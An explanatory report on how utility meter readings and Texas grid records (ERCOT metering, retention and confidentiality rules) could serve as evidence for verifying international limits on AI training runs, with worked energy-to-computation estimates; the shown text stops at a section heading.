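# Electricity meters and grid records as evidence of data-center activity

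## How a data center's electricity is measured, and why a verifier would want the records

Electricity records are the readings that utilities and grid operators keep of the power their customers take from the grid. Utilities need them for billing, and grid operators need them to balance supply and demand. A data center, a building or group of buildings full of computers, leaves such records like any other large customer. Researchers who study how states could check each other's compliance with an agreement on artificial intelligence (AI) have proposed using electricity consumption as evidence. Training a large AI model takes a great deal of power for weeks or months, and the company training it usually does not control the utility's meter.

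In the simplest case, an international agreement forbids training runs above a certain size, where a training run is the continuous computation, lasting days to months, that produces an AI model. The operator of a known data center covered by the agreement (the company or agency that runs it) declares that it carried out no such run last year. The verifier, the outside party that checks compliance, had no equipment at the site that year, but the local utility has meter readings for the whole year. Whether those readings could show that the declaration is false, or give the verifier any reason to believe it, depends largely on ordinary details of metering, so this section starts with those.

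### From the transmission line to the servers

A large data center typically takes its power from a high-voltage transmission line. A substation at or near the site lowers the voltage, and cables carry the power into the buildings, where it passes through switchgear and battery-backed supplies before reaching the server racks. The utility owns the line, and the operator or its landlord owns everything downstream of the substation. The substation itself may belong to the utility or to the customer, since large customers sometimes build their own. The utility bills the customer from the readings of the revenue meter, a certified meter at or near the boundary between the utility's equipment and the customer's.

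The meter cannot take the full current and voltage of such a connection directly, so it relies on instrument transformers. A current transformer puts out a small current in fixed proportion to the large one, and a voltage transformer does the same for voltage. The meter calculates the power from these two signals, adds it up over time, and scales the result to match the real load. A wrong scaling factor therefore makes the record wrong, as a faulty meter would.

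The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) runs most of the state's grid and publishes detailed metering rules. Its *Settlement Metering Operating Guide* (2026) covers the meters that ERCOT reads for settlement, the process by which a grid operator uses metered energy to work out what market participants owe each other. On an ordinary four-wire connection, ERCOT requires a current transformer on each of the three phases. It allows no splices in the wiring between transformer and meter except at terminal blocks, and it prohibits protective relays on the metering circuit. The meter must be accurate to within 0.15 percent in the standard test, both at full test current and at a tenth of it. The company that owns the wires programs the meter. ERCOT can set the meter's clock remotely, and for an ordinary load it also takes routine readings remotely, without relying on the customer. The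 meter logs power failures, clock changes, reprogramming and entries into test mode, and ERCOT collects this log with the readings.

ERCOT requires the meter to hold only 45 days of 15-minute readings, after which new readings overwrite the oldest. A verifier who checked the meter a year later would probably find no readings from the period in dispute, and would have to go to the database of whoever collected them. Each country's rules determine how long such databases are kept. The meter can also be programmed to correct its readings for losses in the line and the power transformer, so the verifier would want the meter's settings as well as its readings.

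The Texas rules govern only the meters that ERCOT polls. A data center that buys power as an ordinary retail customer may have a meter that the wires company reads under other rules. The devices are much the same elsewhere, but different parties can test and read them.

Besides the revenue meter, the operator has its own meters on the switchgear and often on individual racks, and the chips report their own power draw. A verifier could learn far more from these readings about what the machines were doing, but they are controlled by the operator, whose claims the verifier is trying to check.

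### Power, energy and four kinds of record

Power is the rate at which a site uses electricity at a given moment, usually measured in megawatts (MW) for data centers. Energy is the total electricity used over a period, measured in megawatt-hours (MWh). In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) estimate that 100,000 of Nvidia's widely used H100 AI chips draw about 130 MW. A site that held that level for a day would use 3,120 MWh, and each 15-minute reading would be 32.5 MWh.

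Utilities and grid operators keep four main kinds of record, which differ mostly in their time resolution. The figures here are typical.

| Record | Typical spacing | Entries in a year | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly bill | One total a month | 12 | Charging the customer |
| Interval data | 15 minutes to an hour | 35,040 at 15 minutes | Billing and settlement |
| Control-room telemetry | A few seconds | About 7.9 million at 4 seconds | Running the grid |
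| Phasor measurement unit | Tens of readings a second | About 946 million at 30 a second | Studying fast disturbances |

A monthly bill can show that a site used far more energy in March than in February, but not whether it ran at full power for ten days or at a third of that level for thirty. Interval data can show the difference, and would usually reveal the day on which a large, steady load began. But each reading is the total energy used during an interval, so it doesn't show how power varied within that interval. For example, a site that swings between 100 and 160 MW every second, spending equal time at each level, uses 32.5 MWh in 15 minutes, the same as a site that runs at a constant 130 MW.

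Telemetry consists of live power readings that the control room receives every few seconds. It preserves much more of the shape of the load, but readings four seconds apart can't capture a swing that repeats every second. Phasor measurement units, which record voltage and current with exact time stamps, are fast enough to capture it. Grid companies install them where the grid needs monitoring, so a given data center may have none on its own connection.

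A meter's sampling rate, which is how often it reports, is easy to confuse with its averaging window, which is the period over which it averages each reading. Both matter, because frequent reports do not help if each one is an average over a minute.

### What the electricity does inside

During training, thousands of chips work through a batch of data together, calculate how the model's internal numbers should change, exchange the results and start again. Power use is high while the chips compute and lower while they communicate, and this cycle, called the iteration cadence, repeats about once a second (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026, *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*).

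Inference means running a finished model to answer requests. The chips first process the user's prompt, which uses their arithmetic units heavily, and then generate the answer piece by piece, which is more often limited by memory speed. Because requests arrive and finish at different times, Kimpson and colleagues model the power used for inference as fluctuating without a regular rhythm. They based this model on how serving software schedules its work and did not fit it to measurements from a real facility.

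Agreements would probably define a forbidden run by its amount of computation, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic such as an addition or a multiplication. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, give about 10^25 FLOP for the most powerful systems of 2024. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals and found four that set an outright ceiling on training, ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. Because smaller runs need much less energy, an electricity record might be ample evidence of a breach of the highest limit but nearly useless for detecting a breach of the lowest.

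No meter counts FLOP, of course, and turning energy into computation takes several further assumptions. One of them arises at the site boundary. The revenue meter records everything behind it, including cooling, lighting and the losses in power conversion. Engineers express this overhead as a ratio, the total power of the site divided by the power that reaches the computing equipment. Suppose the ratio is 1.2. A site with 130 MW of servers then draws 156 MW from the grid. If the operator claims a ratio of 1.3, the same 156 MW seems to leave only 120 MW for servers, and the missing 10 MW would run some 7,700 H100s at the rate that Scher and Thiergart use. An error of 0.15 percent in the meter, by contrast, would hide roughly 180. So the precision of the meter is not the weak point. The weak point is that the overhead ratio normally comes from the operator's own instruments. Still, the ratio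 cannot fall below one, and so the utility's reading caps the energy that the servers could have drawn from the grid, whatever the operator claims. (Power that the site generates for itself falls outside that cap.)

### Independent of whom?

Electricity records are third-party evidence because someone other than the data center's operator makes them. But they may not be independent of the host state, meaning the government of the country where the data center is located. In many countries the state owns the utility or the grid operator, and elsewhere it regulates them.

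How far a verifier can trust a utility's records depends on whom it suspects. If a company breaks the rules without its government's knowledge, the utility has no obvious motive to help, and its records are about as reliable as such evidence can be. Scher and Thiergart consider a harder case, because they expect major future AI projects to involve states and see the main threat as a sophisticated, well-resourced government that intends to cheat. The data center's operator and the utility might then answer to the same ministry.

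*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) uses "third party" in a different sense, to describe who reads the evidence. It considers whether the verifier should be a rival state or a third party, and notes that an inspected state may more easily trust a third party to act in good faith. A third-party verifier could still be reading records that only the host state had handled.

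### Known sites, hidden sites, and the past

The verifier in the opening case knows where the data center is. Because the site is declared, the verifier can compare its electricity readings with a list of chips and an account of what they did. A verifier searching for undeclared data centers has no such account, only the electricity records of many customers, a few of whom may be lying about what they do.

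Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents (computing hardware as fast as 10,000 H100s) draws about 10 MW. This is a rounder figure than the 130 MW per 100,000 chips above, though both papers cite an Nvidia data sheet for the same server. A utility can see a steady load of 10 MW, but many other sites have similar loads. They cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers above that size worldwide, along with 137 American cryptocurrency mines that US officials have identified, and there are also smelters, paper mills, chemical plants and large hospitals. A 1 MW load resembles that of a hotel or a cold store, and a 100 kW load resembles those of millions of businesses. They conclude that the size of a load does not by itself identify an AI site. It can narrow a list of suspected sites, particularly in combination with satellite images, because a building that looks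 ordinary from above may still draw an unusually large amount of power.

A verifier who monitors a site live can choose the instrument, ask questions while the machines are running, and request a test, while one who reads old records is limited to what somebody happened to keep. But an operator who knows that a verifier is watching can shape the load to look innocent. The advantage of old utility records is that they can show how the site used electricity before the operator thought a verifier might read them. This advantage will presumably shrink once operators expect verifiers to check the records.

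### How the proposal developed

Wasil and colleagues listed energy monitoring among ten verification methods and classed it with those a state can use without the suspect's consent. They described a passive form, in which a state obtains grid data by espionage, and an active form, in which it uses devices to measure activity on the grid. They argued that a state that knows with reasonable accuracy how much energy reaches a data center should be able to approximate the computation done there. As a precedent, they cited economists who had compared China's reported growth with its energy consumption and suspected that the growth was exaggerated. The precedent is suggestive but loose, since a mismatch in national totals does not show what any one building did. They conceded that coarse measurements might catch only large violations and that converting energy use into FLOP needed more research.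 They also noted that a state could evade the method by masking the energy use or putting the data center inside a power plant. Their discussion of the method runs only a few paragraphs and does not cover how far back grid data might reach.

Scher and Thiergart described one method for hidden sites and another for known ones. In power grid analysis, a verifier looks for hidden data centers by surveilling grids and off-grid generation. They acknowledged that this method is limited, because some naval reactors could supply a site of the size they considered and because chips' performance per watt was rising by about 1.6 times a year. At that rate, computing that took 130 MW would need only about 50 MW two years later. For known sites they proposed power accounting, in which an inspector calculates how much power the declared chips should draw and compares that with the actual draw, to gain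 confidence that no undeclared chips are present. This is difficult when a site mixes old and new chips, or AI and other hardware. They also doubted that power draw would distinguish training from inference if a state was trying to disguise one as the other.

They also suggested a check that suits a utility's archive better than any of these. An operator can show that its chips are idle by cutting their power, and a verifier can confirm this from the site's power draw if it knows about any generators on site. Old interval data could do the same for the past. If the meter recorded almost no power use for the whole of last year, and the site had no other source of power, then no large training run took place there. A verifier can conclude this without knowing what training looks like. Unfortunately, the method works only for operators who shut their sites down, and most operators will want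 to say that their chips were busy with something permitted.

One of the six layers of verification that Baker and colleagues proposed relies on analog sensors, such as power meters, placed inside the data center but outside the chips. The sensors provide an estimate of the total computation. The verifier separately checks the operator's declared work, partly by re-running pieces of it on trusted machines, and then checks whether it adds up to the estimated total. Baker and colleagues thought the scheme might need a sensor for every chip, which would mean millions of devices, to keep the margin of error small, but that one sensor per rack would be enough if the verifier could accept a larger margin. They treated crude classification by power draw, which might distinguish development from deployment, only as a supplement because it is too coarse to fully settle any of their verification goals.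 They also listed unsolved problems, including how to predict the power that a given workload should draw.

By 2026, monitoring power consumption had become a fairly standard proposal for finding hidden capacity. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals, and five included it; Baker and colleagues' proposal was one of the three that did not. Koopmanschap and Barten object that reading utility records requires the utility's cooperation, which a hostile state may well refuse. They list power measurement at known sites separately, as one of several kinds of live monitoring. The opening case doesn't fit well in either category, because the site is known and the readings are old.

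### The utility's meter and the verifier's meter

Some of these proposals would use existing meters, and others would have the verifier install new ones. A result about one kind of meter may not hold for the other. For example, Kimpson and colleagues propose a passive meter on the facility's power input, such as a clamp around the supply cable, which the verifier would secure against tampering. In their simulations, such a meter can detect the iteration cadence if it samples at least twice a second and averages over no more than half a second. A 15-minute reading averages over a period 1,800 times longer, which erases the cadence. A verifier therefore could not apply their method to a year of ordinary interval data, even if it works as well on real data centers as on simulated ones.

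A new meter takes frequent readings, and the verifier knows who has handled it, but it needs the host state's consent and records nothing from before its installation. The utility's meter takes readings less often and others control it, but it was already recording before the new meter was installed.

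## What utilities must record, how long they keep it, and who may see it

The utility's meter was probably running throughout the year in dispute, but the verifier can use its readings only if someone kept them and is allowed to share them. Both depend on local rules, which also affect the quality of the readings, because utilities fill gaps and correct errors long before any inspector arrives.

Texas is a convenient example because ERCOT publishes its rules. Other countries may set longer or shorter retention periods, and their utilities may record at different intervals, so a verifier would have to check both for each country. The rules also change over time, and in the overview of its *Nodal Protocols*, the main rulebook of the Texas market, ERCOT (2026) provides that a company's obligations depend on the version in force when it acted or failed to act. A verifier asking in 2029 about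 a run in 2026 would therefore have to read the 2026 text. A longer retention period adopted in 2028 would not restore readings that a company had lawfully deleted in 2027.

### Who reads the meter

Under the metering section of the same rulebook (ERCOT, 2025), ERCOT reads some meters itself, mostly at power stations, batteries and links to other grids. The company that owns the local wires reads the meters of ordinary customers, which would normally include a data center that only consumes power. However, a site of at least 10 MW can choose to have a meter that ERCOT reads if it registers as a Load Resource, meaning a customer that offers to adjust its consumption to help the grid.

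The choice affects how much a verifier can take for granted. ERCOT requires the accuracy limit, memory and event log described earlier only for meters that it reads itself. If the wires company reads the meter, the clock may be wrong by up to 5 percent of a 15-minute interval, or 45 seconds, compared with 9 seconds for a meter that ERCOT reads, though an error of that size hardly matters when dating a run that lasted weeks. For testing and maintenance, ERCOT mostly defers to whichever government authority regulates the wires company. The wires company may not own the meter, because a state utility commission rule allows competitive ownership of many ordinary meters, but only wires companies may send ERCOT the readings used for settlement.

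Wires companies must send ERCOT their meter readings at least once a month. For a site with an interval meter, the readings are energy totals for every 15 minutes. New and replacement meters must be able to record every five minutes, but a wires company that records at shorter intervals adds the readings up into 15-minute totals before sending them. Its own database may therefore hold three times as many readings for a site as ERCOT's. Five-minute totals are still far too coarse to show the iteration cadence, but they would date the start of a run more closely and show short interruptions that a 15-minute total blurs, so a verifier should ask the wires company first.

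A customer in ERCOT's region with a load above 1 MW may install a device that splits its meter's signal into as many as four parts, each with its own account number and, if the customer wants, its own electricity retailer. The customer decides how to divide the load, provided that each part stays positive. A site that draws 156 MW could appear in ERCOT's database as four customers of 39 MW each, or as one of 150 MW and three of 2 MW. ERCOT doesn't receive the master meter's readings in such cases, but the wires company has them and must check that the parts add up to the whole. The arrangement is legitimate and lets a large customer buy from several retailers at once, but a verifier who asked ERCOT for a single account's record could miss most of the site.

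### Gaps, estimates and corrections

Raw readings pass through several checks before anyone sends a bill. In its rules on data acquisition, ERCOT (2024) lists the tests it runs each time it collects data from one of its own meters. It flags missing intervals, counts zeros and power outages, and looks for readings that fall outside set limits or change too much from one interval to the next. If a site has a backup meter, ERCOT compares its readings with the main meter's. It also compares the sum of the interval readings with the change in the meter's running total.

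For ordinary customers, ERCOT's rules leave validating, editing and estimating meter readings to the wires company. ERCOT itself confirms that the right company is reporting for the account. The wires company follows an industry standard, but ERCOT excuses it from two of the standard's manual checks, including one for sudden spikes. ERCOT's database therefore gives the verifier a second copy of the wires company's figures but no independent check on them.

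When no reading arrives, ERCOT estimates the customer's load so that it can still settle the market for that day. The method depends on whether ERCOT classes the customer as weather-sensitive. For customers that are not, including those with certain large-business load profiles, it copies the load from the most recent day with data that fell on the same day of the week, going back up to 12 months and treating holidays as Sundays. For weather-sensitive customers, it searches the previous 365 days for days of the same type (weekday or weekend) with a similar peak temperature at a similar hour. It ranks these days by how closely their hourly temperatures match those of the missing day, weighting temperature level at 70 percent and pattern at 30 percent, and copies the customer's load from the best match.

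Suppose a data center idles at 20 MW, then begins a training run on a Monday and its load rises to 156 MW. If the readings for that Monday to Friday are lost, the first method copies the previous week's readings, so the estimate shows five more days at 20 MW. It omits 16,320 MWh, and the run appears to start on Saturday. If the readings were instead lost for the week after the run ended, the estimate would show the run continuing for another week. Neither record would look odd, because the copied values are real earlier readings from the same site.

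A verifier therefore needs to know which readings are estimates and should not count them as evidence either way. ERCOT requires wires companies to mark estimated readings when they submit them. It also sends each company a list of accounts for which it has received no data for 38 days, and the company then has two business days to supply it. An estimate still in the archive after months would need an explanation.

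The missing week would leave a trace elsewhere. For every 15-minute interval, ERCOT calculates unaccounted-for energy:

unaccounted-for energy = total generation − total load adjusted for losses

Imports count as generation and exports as load. In the example, the estimate for the data center would leave out 34 MWh that power stations supplied in each interval, and this amount would go into the total. But ERCOT calculates one total for its whole grid, which also includes positive and negative errors from every other customer. It then divides that total among customers by a formula that gives those connected at high voltage with interval meters a tenth of the weight of small customers without interval meters. The total might prompt someone to look for a missing load, but it would not identify the site.

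ERCOT can do better when one of its own meters fails, because there is often another instrument nearby. Its *Settlement Metering Operating Guide* gives invented examples. In one, a current transformer on one of three phases has failed, so the meter records 20 MWh when the true figure is 30. Earlier test reports show that the phases usually carry equal loads, so ERCOT multiplies the reading by 1.5. In another, lightning has destroyed both the main and the backup meter at a power station but left the control-room telemetry intact. ERCOT finds a similar period when both were working, in which the telemetry added up to 30 MWh and the meter recorded 26, and scales the telemetry for the missing period by 26/30. If telemetry and meter readings both survive for an undisputed month, a verifier could use their ratio to test the meter readings for a disputed month.

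Corrections create an audit trail mainly because several parties hold copies. If a later round of settlement changes the data for a customer whose meter ERCOT reads, ERCOT sends the new figures to the wires company and the customer's supplier, unless they have asked not to receive them. It also puts a time stamp on changes to the characteristics of an account. A wires company or retailer that disputes an account's history can file a formal objection, which would leave a further record. For ordinary customers, ERCOT passes the wires company's readings to the retailer or makes them available on request. The verifier may thus be able to compare three copies of the same year of data, held by three organizations, and ask about any day on which they differ. (Whether a government could have all three changed is a separate problem.)

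### Meter tests and the papers behind a reading

Each year, ERCOT requires the wires company to test every meter that ERCOT polls, in the same month as the previous test. The company sends ERCOT the report within 14 days and, under the metering guide, keeps the test record for at least six years. If a calibration error exceeds twice the permitted limit, the company must notify ERCOT promptly. Its test instruments must be recertified at least once a year, with certification traceable to the US national standards laboratory. ERCOT can audit the installation or ask to witness a test.

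Instrument transformers need testing less often than meters. The ordinary magnetic kind needs no periodic test, and a type that uses capacitors to step down the voltage needs one about every five years. This schedule is reasonable if the devices are as stable as ERCOT assumes, but it means an annual meter test does not cover everything between the power line and the database.

An error in the scaling factor is more serious. ERCOT's guide gives the example of a site where transformers reduce the voltage by a factor of 60 and the current by a factor of 120, so the true energy is 7,200 times what reaches the meter. If someone entered 100 instead of 120 for the current, every reading would be a sixth too low. A data center drawing 156 MW would appear to draw 130 MW, and the missing 26 MW could run 20,000 H100s.

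The paperwork for an ERCOT-polled meter is detailed enough for a verifier to catch such a mistake. When the wires company applies for approval of a new installation, ERCOT requires the meter's program file, the calculation of the multiplier, drawings of the metering circuit and readable photographs of the transformers' nameplates. If a transformer sits inside other equipment, an engineer's sealed statement can replace the photograph. ERCOT keeps copies of the drawings and the certification form. A verifier with the whole file could recalculate the multiplier without visiting the site, though only a visit would show whether the transformers in the photographs are still connected.

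ERCOT's rules give no such guarantee for ordinary customers' meters. The wires company must test and audit them as the relevant authorities require, and ERCOT's clause on those tests adds no interval of its own. The clause allows an affected market participant to attend the tests. An agreement could give the verifier a similar right, but only for future tests.

### One, three and seven years later

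Minimum retention periods vary a good deal even within Texas. Under *16 TX Admin Code § 25.491*, electricity retailers must keep the records needed to show compliance with the utility commission's rules and to support the investigation of customer complaints. They must keep these records for two years unless another rule specifies otherwise. The records probably include the interval readings used to bill a data center, because the retailer could hardly answer a complaint about the bill without them.

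The shortest retention periods are for fast recordings. Fault recorders capture voltage and current in great detail when something goes wrong on the grid. ERCOT's *Nodal Operating Guides* (2026) require the recorders' owners to keep the data for 20 days if they installed or replaced the equipment after 1 June 2024, and for 10 days if it is older. But if ERCOT or a body that oversees grid reliability has requested and received a recording, the owner must keep it for three years from the date of the event.

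The table compares these periods with an inspection one, three or seven years after a run.

| Texas record | Minimum period | After one year | After three years | After seven years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15-minute readings inside an ERCOT-polled meter | 45 days | Probably overwritten | Overwritten | Overwritten |
| Fault recording, older equipment | 10 days | May be gone | May be gone | May be gone |
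| Fault recording, newer equipment | 20 days | May be gone | May be gone | May be gone |
| Fault recording supplied on request | 3 years | Must exist | Duty just ending | May be gone |
| Retailer's required records | 2 years | Must exist | May be gone | May be gone |
| Test records of an ERCOT-polled meter | 6 years | Must exist | Must exist | May be gone |

The verifier would most want the 15-minute readings in the databases of ERCOT and the wires company. ERCOT presumably keeps at least a year of interval data readily accessible, since when estimating, it may copy a day's data from up to 12 months earlier. The verifier would want a definite retention period in writing before relying on that inference.

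An inspection one year after the run ends looks fairly promising. If the run lasted three months, its first readings would then be 15 months old. That may be too old for ERCOT's estimation routine, but it is well within the two years that the retailer keeps readings.

After three years the retailer may have deleted its records, but the test records must still exist, at least for a meter that ERCOT reads. The verifier could then prove that the meter was accurate in the year of the run but be unable to find its readings.

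None of the minimum retention periods in the table reaches seven years. Utilities can keep interval data longer than the minimum, and may well keep them for decades, because the data take up little space and no one deletes them. But an agreement that allows inspectors to look back seven years should not depend on utilities keeping data longer than required.

### Saving the fast records

Utilities keep fault recordings only briefly because sampling at such a high rate produces so much data. ERCOT requires at least 16 samples in each cycle of the alternating current, or 960 samples a second on a 60 Hz grid. A recorder that ran all year would collect about 30 billion samples on every channel. The rules therefore allow a recorder to save data only after a trigger, such as a fall in voltage, and to save as little as 60 cycles, or one second.

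ERCOT can require a recorder at any site with a peak load of 75 MW or more, enough to run about 48,000 H100s at an overhead ratio of 1.2. The wires company then has 18 months to install it, unless ERCOT grants an extension or the company explains in writing why installation is infeasible. A verifier could use the recordings to determine how much power a site was drawing at the moment of a disturbance. But a recording of the minimum length, one second, would cover only about one training iteration, so it could not show that the rise and fall in power repeats.

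A second kind of instrument, the dynamic disturbance recorder, would be more useful. It saves at least 30 values a second for at least three minutes, long enough to cover about 180 iterations. But ERCOT places these recorders mainly at large power stations and on critical parts of the transmission network, covering at least one network element for every 3,000 MW of peak demand. The verifier gets no data from them unless one is near the data center and either records continuously or is triggered by a disturbance during the run.

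The three-year rule for requested recordings already works as a small preservation order, because once a recording is requested, the owner must keep for three years what it could otherwise delete after 20 days. But the request has to come within the first 10 or 20 days, and the verifier in this case becomes suspicious only a year later. An agreement could solve this with a standing duty to treat every fast recording from a declared site as requested from the moment it exists. The operator would then also not learn from individual requests which weeks interest the verifier.

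Such a duty would cost little for a limited number of declared sites. Ten years of telemetry at four-second spacing is about 79 million readings, or 630 megabytes at eight bytes each. Even phasor data at 30 readings a second would need only about 7.6 gigabytes a year for each quantity measured. Storage becomes expensive when a grid company has to keep fast data from every instrument on its network, but an agreement need not require that. Undeclared sites would be harder to cover, because nobody knows in advance which customers' data to save. For those, it might be sensible to keep ordinary interval data for all customers above a certain size and give up on the fast records.

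In Texas, the host state's regulator would have to approve a longer retention period. State law does not let a revision of ERCOT's protocols take effect until the Public Utility Commission approves it, according to an ERCOT filing on some rule changes (ERCOT, 2024). ERCOT's board recommended those changes on 23 April 2024, the commission approved them on 13 June, and one of them, which allows separate metering of a load behind a generator's meter, took effect on 1 July. So once the committee work is finished, a cooperative state could extend retention within a few months, but a state that preferred the records to disappear could leave the rules as they are.

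### Who may see a customer's readings

A verifier may not be allowed to see a record even if it still exists. ERCOT classes many kinds of market data as protected, so recipients may share them only as the rules permit. For most of these data the protection expires, after 60 days for a power station's metered output and after 180 days for the total consumption of a retailer's customers. ERCOT's list of protected data gives no expiry date for consumption data that identify a particular customer or account.

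State regulation also limits disclosure. The Texas Administrative Code's *Publication of Resource and Load Information* requires ERCOT to publish market information in aggregated form after two days, but forbids it in any event to disclose "competitively sensitive consumption data". A data center operator could easily argue that its load curve qualifies, since a competitor could learn from it when new hardware came into use and how heavily the site was loaded. Aggregated figures are of little help to the verifier because a rise of 136 MW at one site is easily lost among the other customers of a large area.

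This protection has some narrow gaps. If a data center registers as a Load Resource, some of its metered data might become public after 60 days, provided ERCOT treats them as it treats a power station's. A retailer's total consumption loses its protection after 180 days, and if the retailer had only one large customer, that total would be close to the customer's own consumption. The protection for individual customers would presumably prevail in that case. ERCOT also publishes a monthly list with the name and capacity of each power station that shares a private network with other users. The list deliberately omits customer information, but a verifier can use it to see where a large load might be located behind a generator.

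A verifier would do better to seek the records through official disclosure channels. ERCOT has separate provisions for disclosure to the state commission, federal regulators and other government authorities. The Texas Administrative Code also requires retailers to give the commission the records they must keep. A foreign or international inspector may not count as such an authority and would probably need one to collect the data on its behalf. The verifier would then depend on the host state for the records, which is a serious drawback if that state is under suspicion.

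A customer can also authorize the release of its usage history, which ERCOT otherwise treats as proprietary. The authorization must be given in a manner that the commission has approved. An agreement could therefore require every data center operator to sign a release for past and future readings when it declares a site. The wires company could then send the data straight to the verifier without any change to the confidentiality rules. A refusal to sign would be visible at once, before any dispute about a particular run.

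Consent does not work for a search for undeclared sites, because a customer hiding a data center will not agree to release its records. The verifier would have to ask for the records of every large customer, including factories and hospitals that have nothing to do with AI. Under ERCOT's definitions, information redacted so that nobody can identify the customer is no longer proprietary customer information. A wires company could therefore perhaps supply anonymous load curves, and the verifier could ask for names only where a curve looked suspicious. This might work well for small customers, but a steady load of 150 MW is hard to make anonymous. There may be only one customer of that size in the district, and anyone with a map could guess which one it is.

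## How much computation a quantity of electricity implies

Electricity meters record megawatt-hours, but the agreement sets its limit in FLOP. To convert a year of readings into FLOP, a verifier needs three things that aren't in the utility's database: which chips the site had, an estimate of how much power each one drew, and an estimate of how much of its top speed the operator's software achieved.

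### A worked example

Take a site with 100,000 H100s that draws a steady 130 MW for 90 days. Its meter record consists of 8,640 quarter-hour readings of 32.5 MWh each, which add up to about 281 gigawatt-hours (a gigawatt-hour, or GWh, is 1,000 MWh). Assume that each chip can perform 989 trillion operations a second, its peak rate for the 16-bit numbers common in training. Assume also that the training software achieves 40 percent of that peak, a share that engineers call utilization. There are 7,776,000 seconds in 90 days, so the site performs

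100,000 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.40 × 7,776,000 ≈ 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP

or about 1.1 × 10^21 FLOP for each MWh. The total depends directly on the assumed utilization. At 30 percent it would be 2.3 × 10^26 FLOP, and at 50 percent 3.8 × 10^26, with the same reading on the meter if the power stayed the same.

The 130 MW was originally an estimate for servers at full power, excluding cooling and other overhead. It is also a fair figure for the average draw of the whole site, because servers seldom run at their maximum. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks the resources behind AI, used a similar calculation to estimate the energy xAI needed to train its model Grok 4. It multiplied the H100's maximum of 700 W by 2.03 for the other computing hardware, by 1.2 for cooling and power conversion, and by 0.75 because average draw during training is below the peak. This gives 1.28 kW per chip, or 128 MW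 for 100,000 chips.

Grok 4 also provides a rough check of the conversion. Epoch AI estimates that the training run took 246 million H100-hours and 310 GWh, which at 1.1 × 10^21 FLOP per MWh would be 3.4 × 10^26 FLOP. Its estimate of the computation itself is about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which would need a utilization of 57 percent. The two figures differ by a factor of about 1.5, even though nobody was trying to hide the run. The check is loose because Epoch had to rely on vague public statements by xAI. On-site gas turbines also seem to have supplied most of the power, so the energy figure is not a utility reading.

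### What each kind of record resolves

On the 100,000-chip site, a run of 10^25 FLOP takes about 70 hours and a run of 10^24 about 7 hours. The table shows how many meter readings a run of each size would span. Its last column compares the run's energy with the energy on a 30-day bill if the site drew a constant 130 MW.

| Size of run | Duration | Energy | Quarter-hour readings | Hourly readings | Share of a 30-day bill |
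|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 7 hours | 913 MWh | 28 | 7 | 1% |
| 10^25 FLOP | 70 hours | 9,130 MWh | 281 | 70 | 10% |
| 10^26 FLOP | 29 days | 91,300 MWh | 2,809 | 702 | 98% |
| 10^27 FLOP | 293 days | 913,000 MWh | 28,087 | 7,022 | Nearly ten full bills |

How much a verifier can learn from a monthly bill depends on what else the site was doing. A site that idles at 20 MW throughout a 30-day month uses 14,400 MWh. A run of 10^25 FLOP adds about 7,700 MWh, which raises the month's electricity use by more than half, but so would any other extra load of 11 MW running all month. A run of 10^24 FLOP adds about 770 MWh, or 5 percent, which the verifier might attribute to hot weather.

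Hourly readings would show both runs at this site as clear blocks of high load. They would also show quite accurately when a sharp start occurred. If the load jumps from 20 MW to 130 MW during an hour, the time of the jump can be calculated from the energy recorded for that hour. Quarter-hour readings show interruptions better. A half-hour stop to replace failed equipment could leave one or two quarter-hour readings near the idle level, while hourly readings would show only reduced power for an hour or two, which might have many causes.

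These comparisons all assume that the site starts out idle. If it was already using 120 MW for inference when the operator switched its chips to training, the readings might rise by 10 MW or not at all. Shorter intervals wouldn't help much, because the chips' workload might change without changing the energy total.

### A site near one gigawatt

The largest sites can now do the same computation in the time covered by far fewer meter readings. Amazon's New Carlisle site, which the AI company Anthropic uses, has about 1,037 MW available for its computing hardware, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). Epoch AI estimates its computing capacity at 818,000 H100-equivalents. At 40 percent utilization, New Carlisle could perform the example's 90 days of computation in 11 days. A run of 10^25 FLOP would take 8.6 hours, or 34 quarter-hour readings.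 A run of 10^24 FLOP would take 51 minutes, which is a little over three quarter-hour readings and less than one hourly reading.

However, an operator does not have to use the whole site for one run. A run of 10^24 FLOP on a tenth of New Carlisle would last 8.6 hours and change the site's load by at most a tenth. The run would use about the same energy but would be harder to distinguish from ordinary variation in the site's load.

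The amount of computation a megawatt-hour implies also depends on the type of chip. OpenAI's Abilene site has less power (824 MW) than New Carlisle but more computing capacity (1,019,000 H100-equivalents). A megawatt-hour at Abilene therefore implies about 57 percent more potential computation than one at New Carlisle. A verifier with the wrong list of chips could easily make an error of this size, even with a perfect meter. The 57 percent figure is uncertain because Epoch expects its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth only about 80 percent of the time.

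The conversion rate also changes over time, because chips become roughly 40 percent more efficient each year, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. A run of a given size can also finish sooner, because the computing capacity of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, by Epoch AI's count. The largest site now, Colossus 2, has 1,475,000 H100-equivalents and could perform 10^24 FLOP in 29 minutes on the same assumptions. After one more doubling, the run would fit into a single quarter-hour reading. In practice it would probably take longer, because it is hard for software to keep so many chips busy on such a small job. Even so, quarter-hour data seem a poor basis for enforcing the lowest ceilings at the largest sites.

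### The meter's own error

The meter contributes little to the uncertainty. An error of 0.15 percent, ERCOT's limit for the meters it reads itself, equals the electricity use of only 150 H100s at the example site. ERCOT's *General Specifications for EPS Meters* (2024) also requires those meters to comply with the American C12 metering standards. The instrument transformers add their own errors. If the current and voltage transformers were each off by 0.3 percent, a common accuracy class, and both errors were in the same direction as the meter's, the total would be 0.75 percent, or 750 chips.

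Over 90 days, these errors come to 4.6 × 10^23 and 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP respectively, so an error that is negligible against a ceiling of 10^26 FLOP could exceed a ceiling of 10^24. An error that scales every reading by the same factor would not hide a run from someone looking for changes in load. It matters when the verifier compares the site's total energy use with the amount that the operator's declared work should have needed.

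### Why an operation has no fixed energy cost

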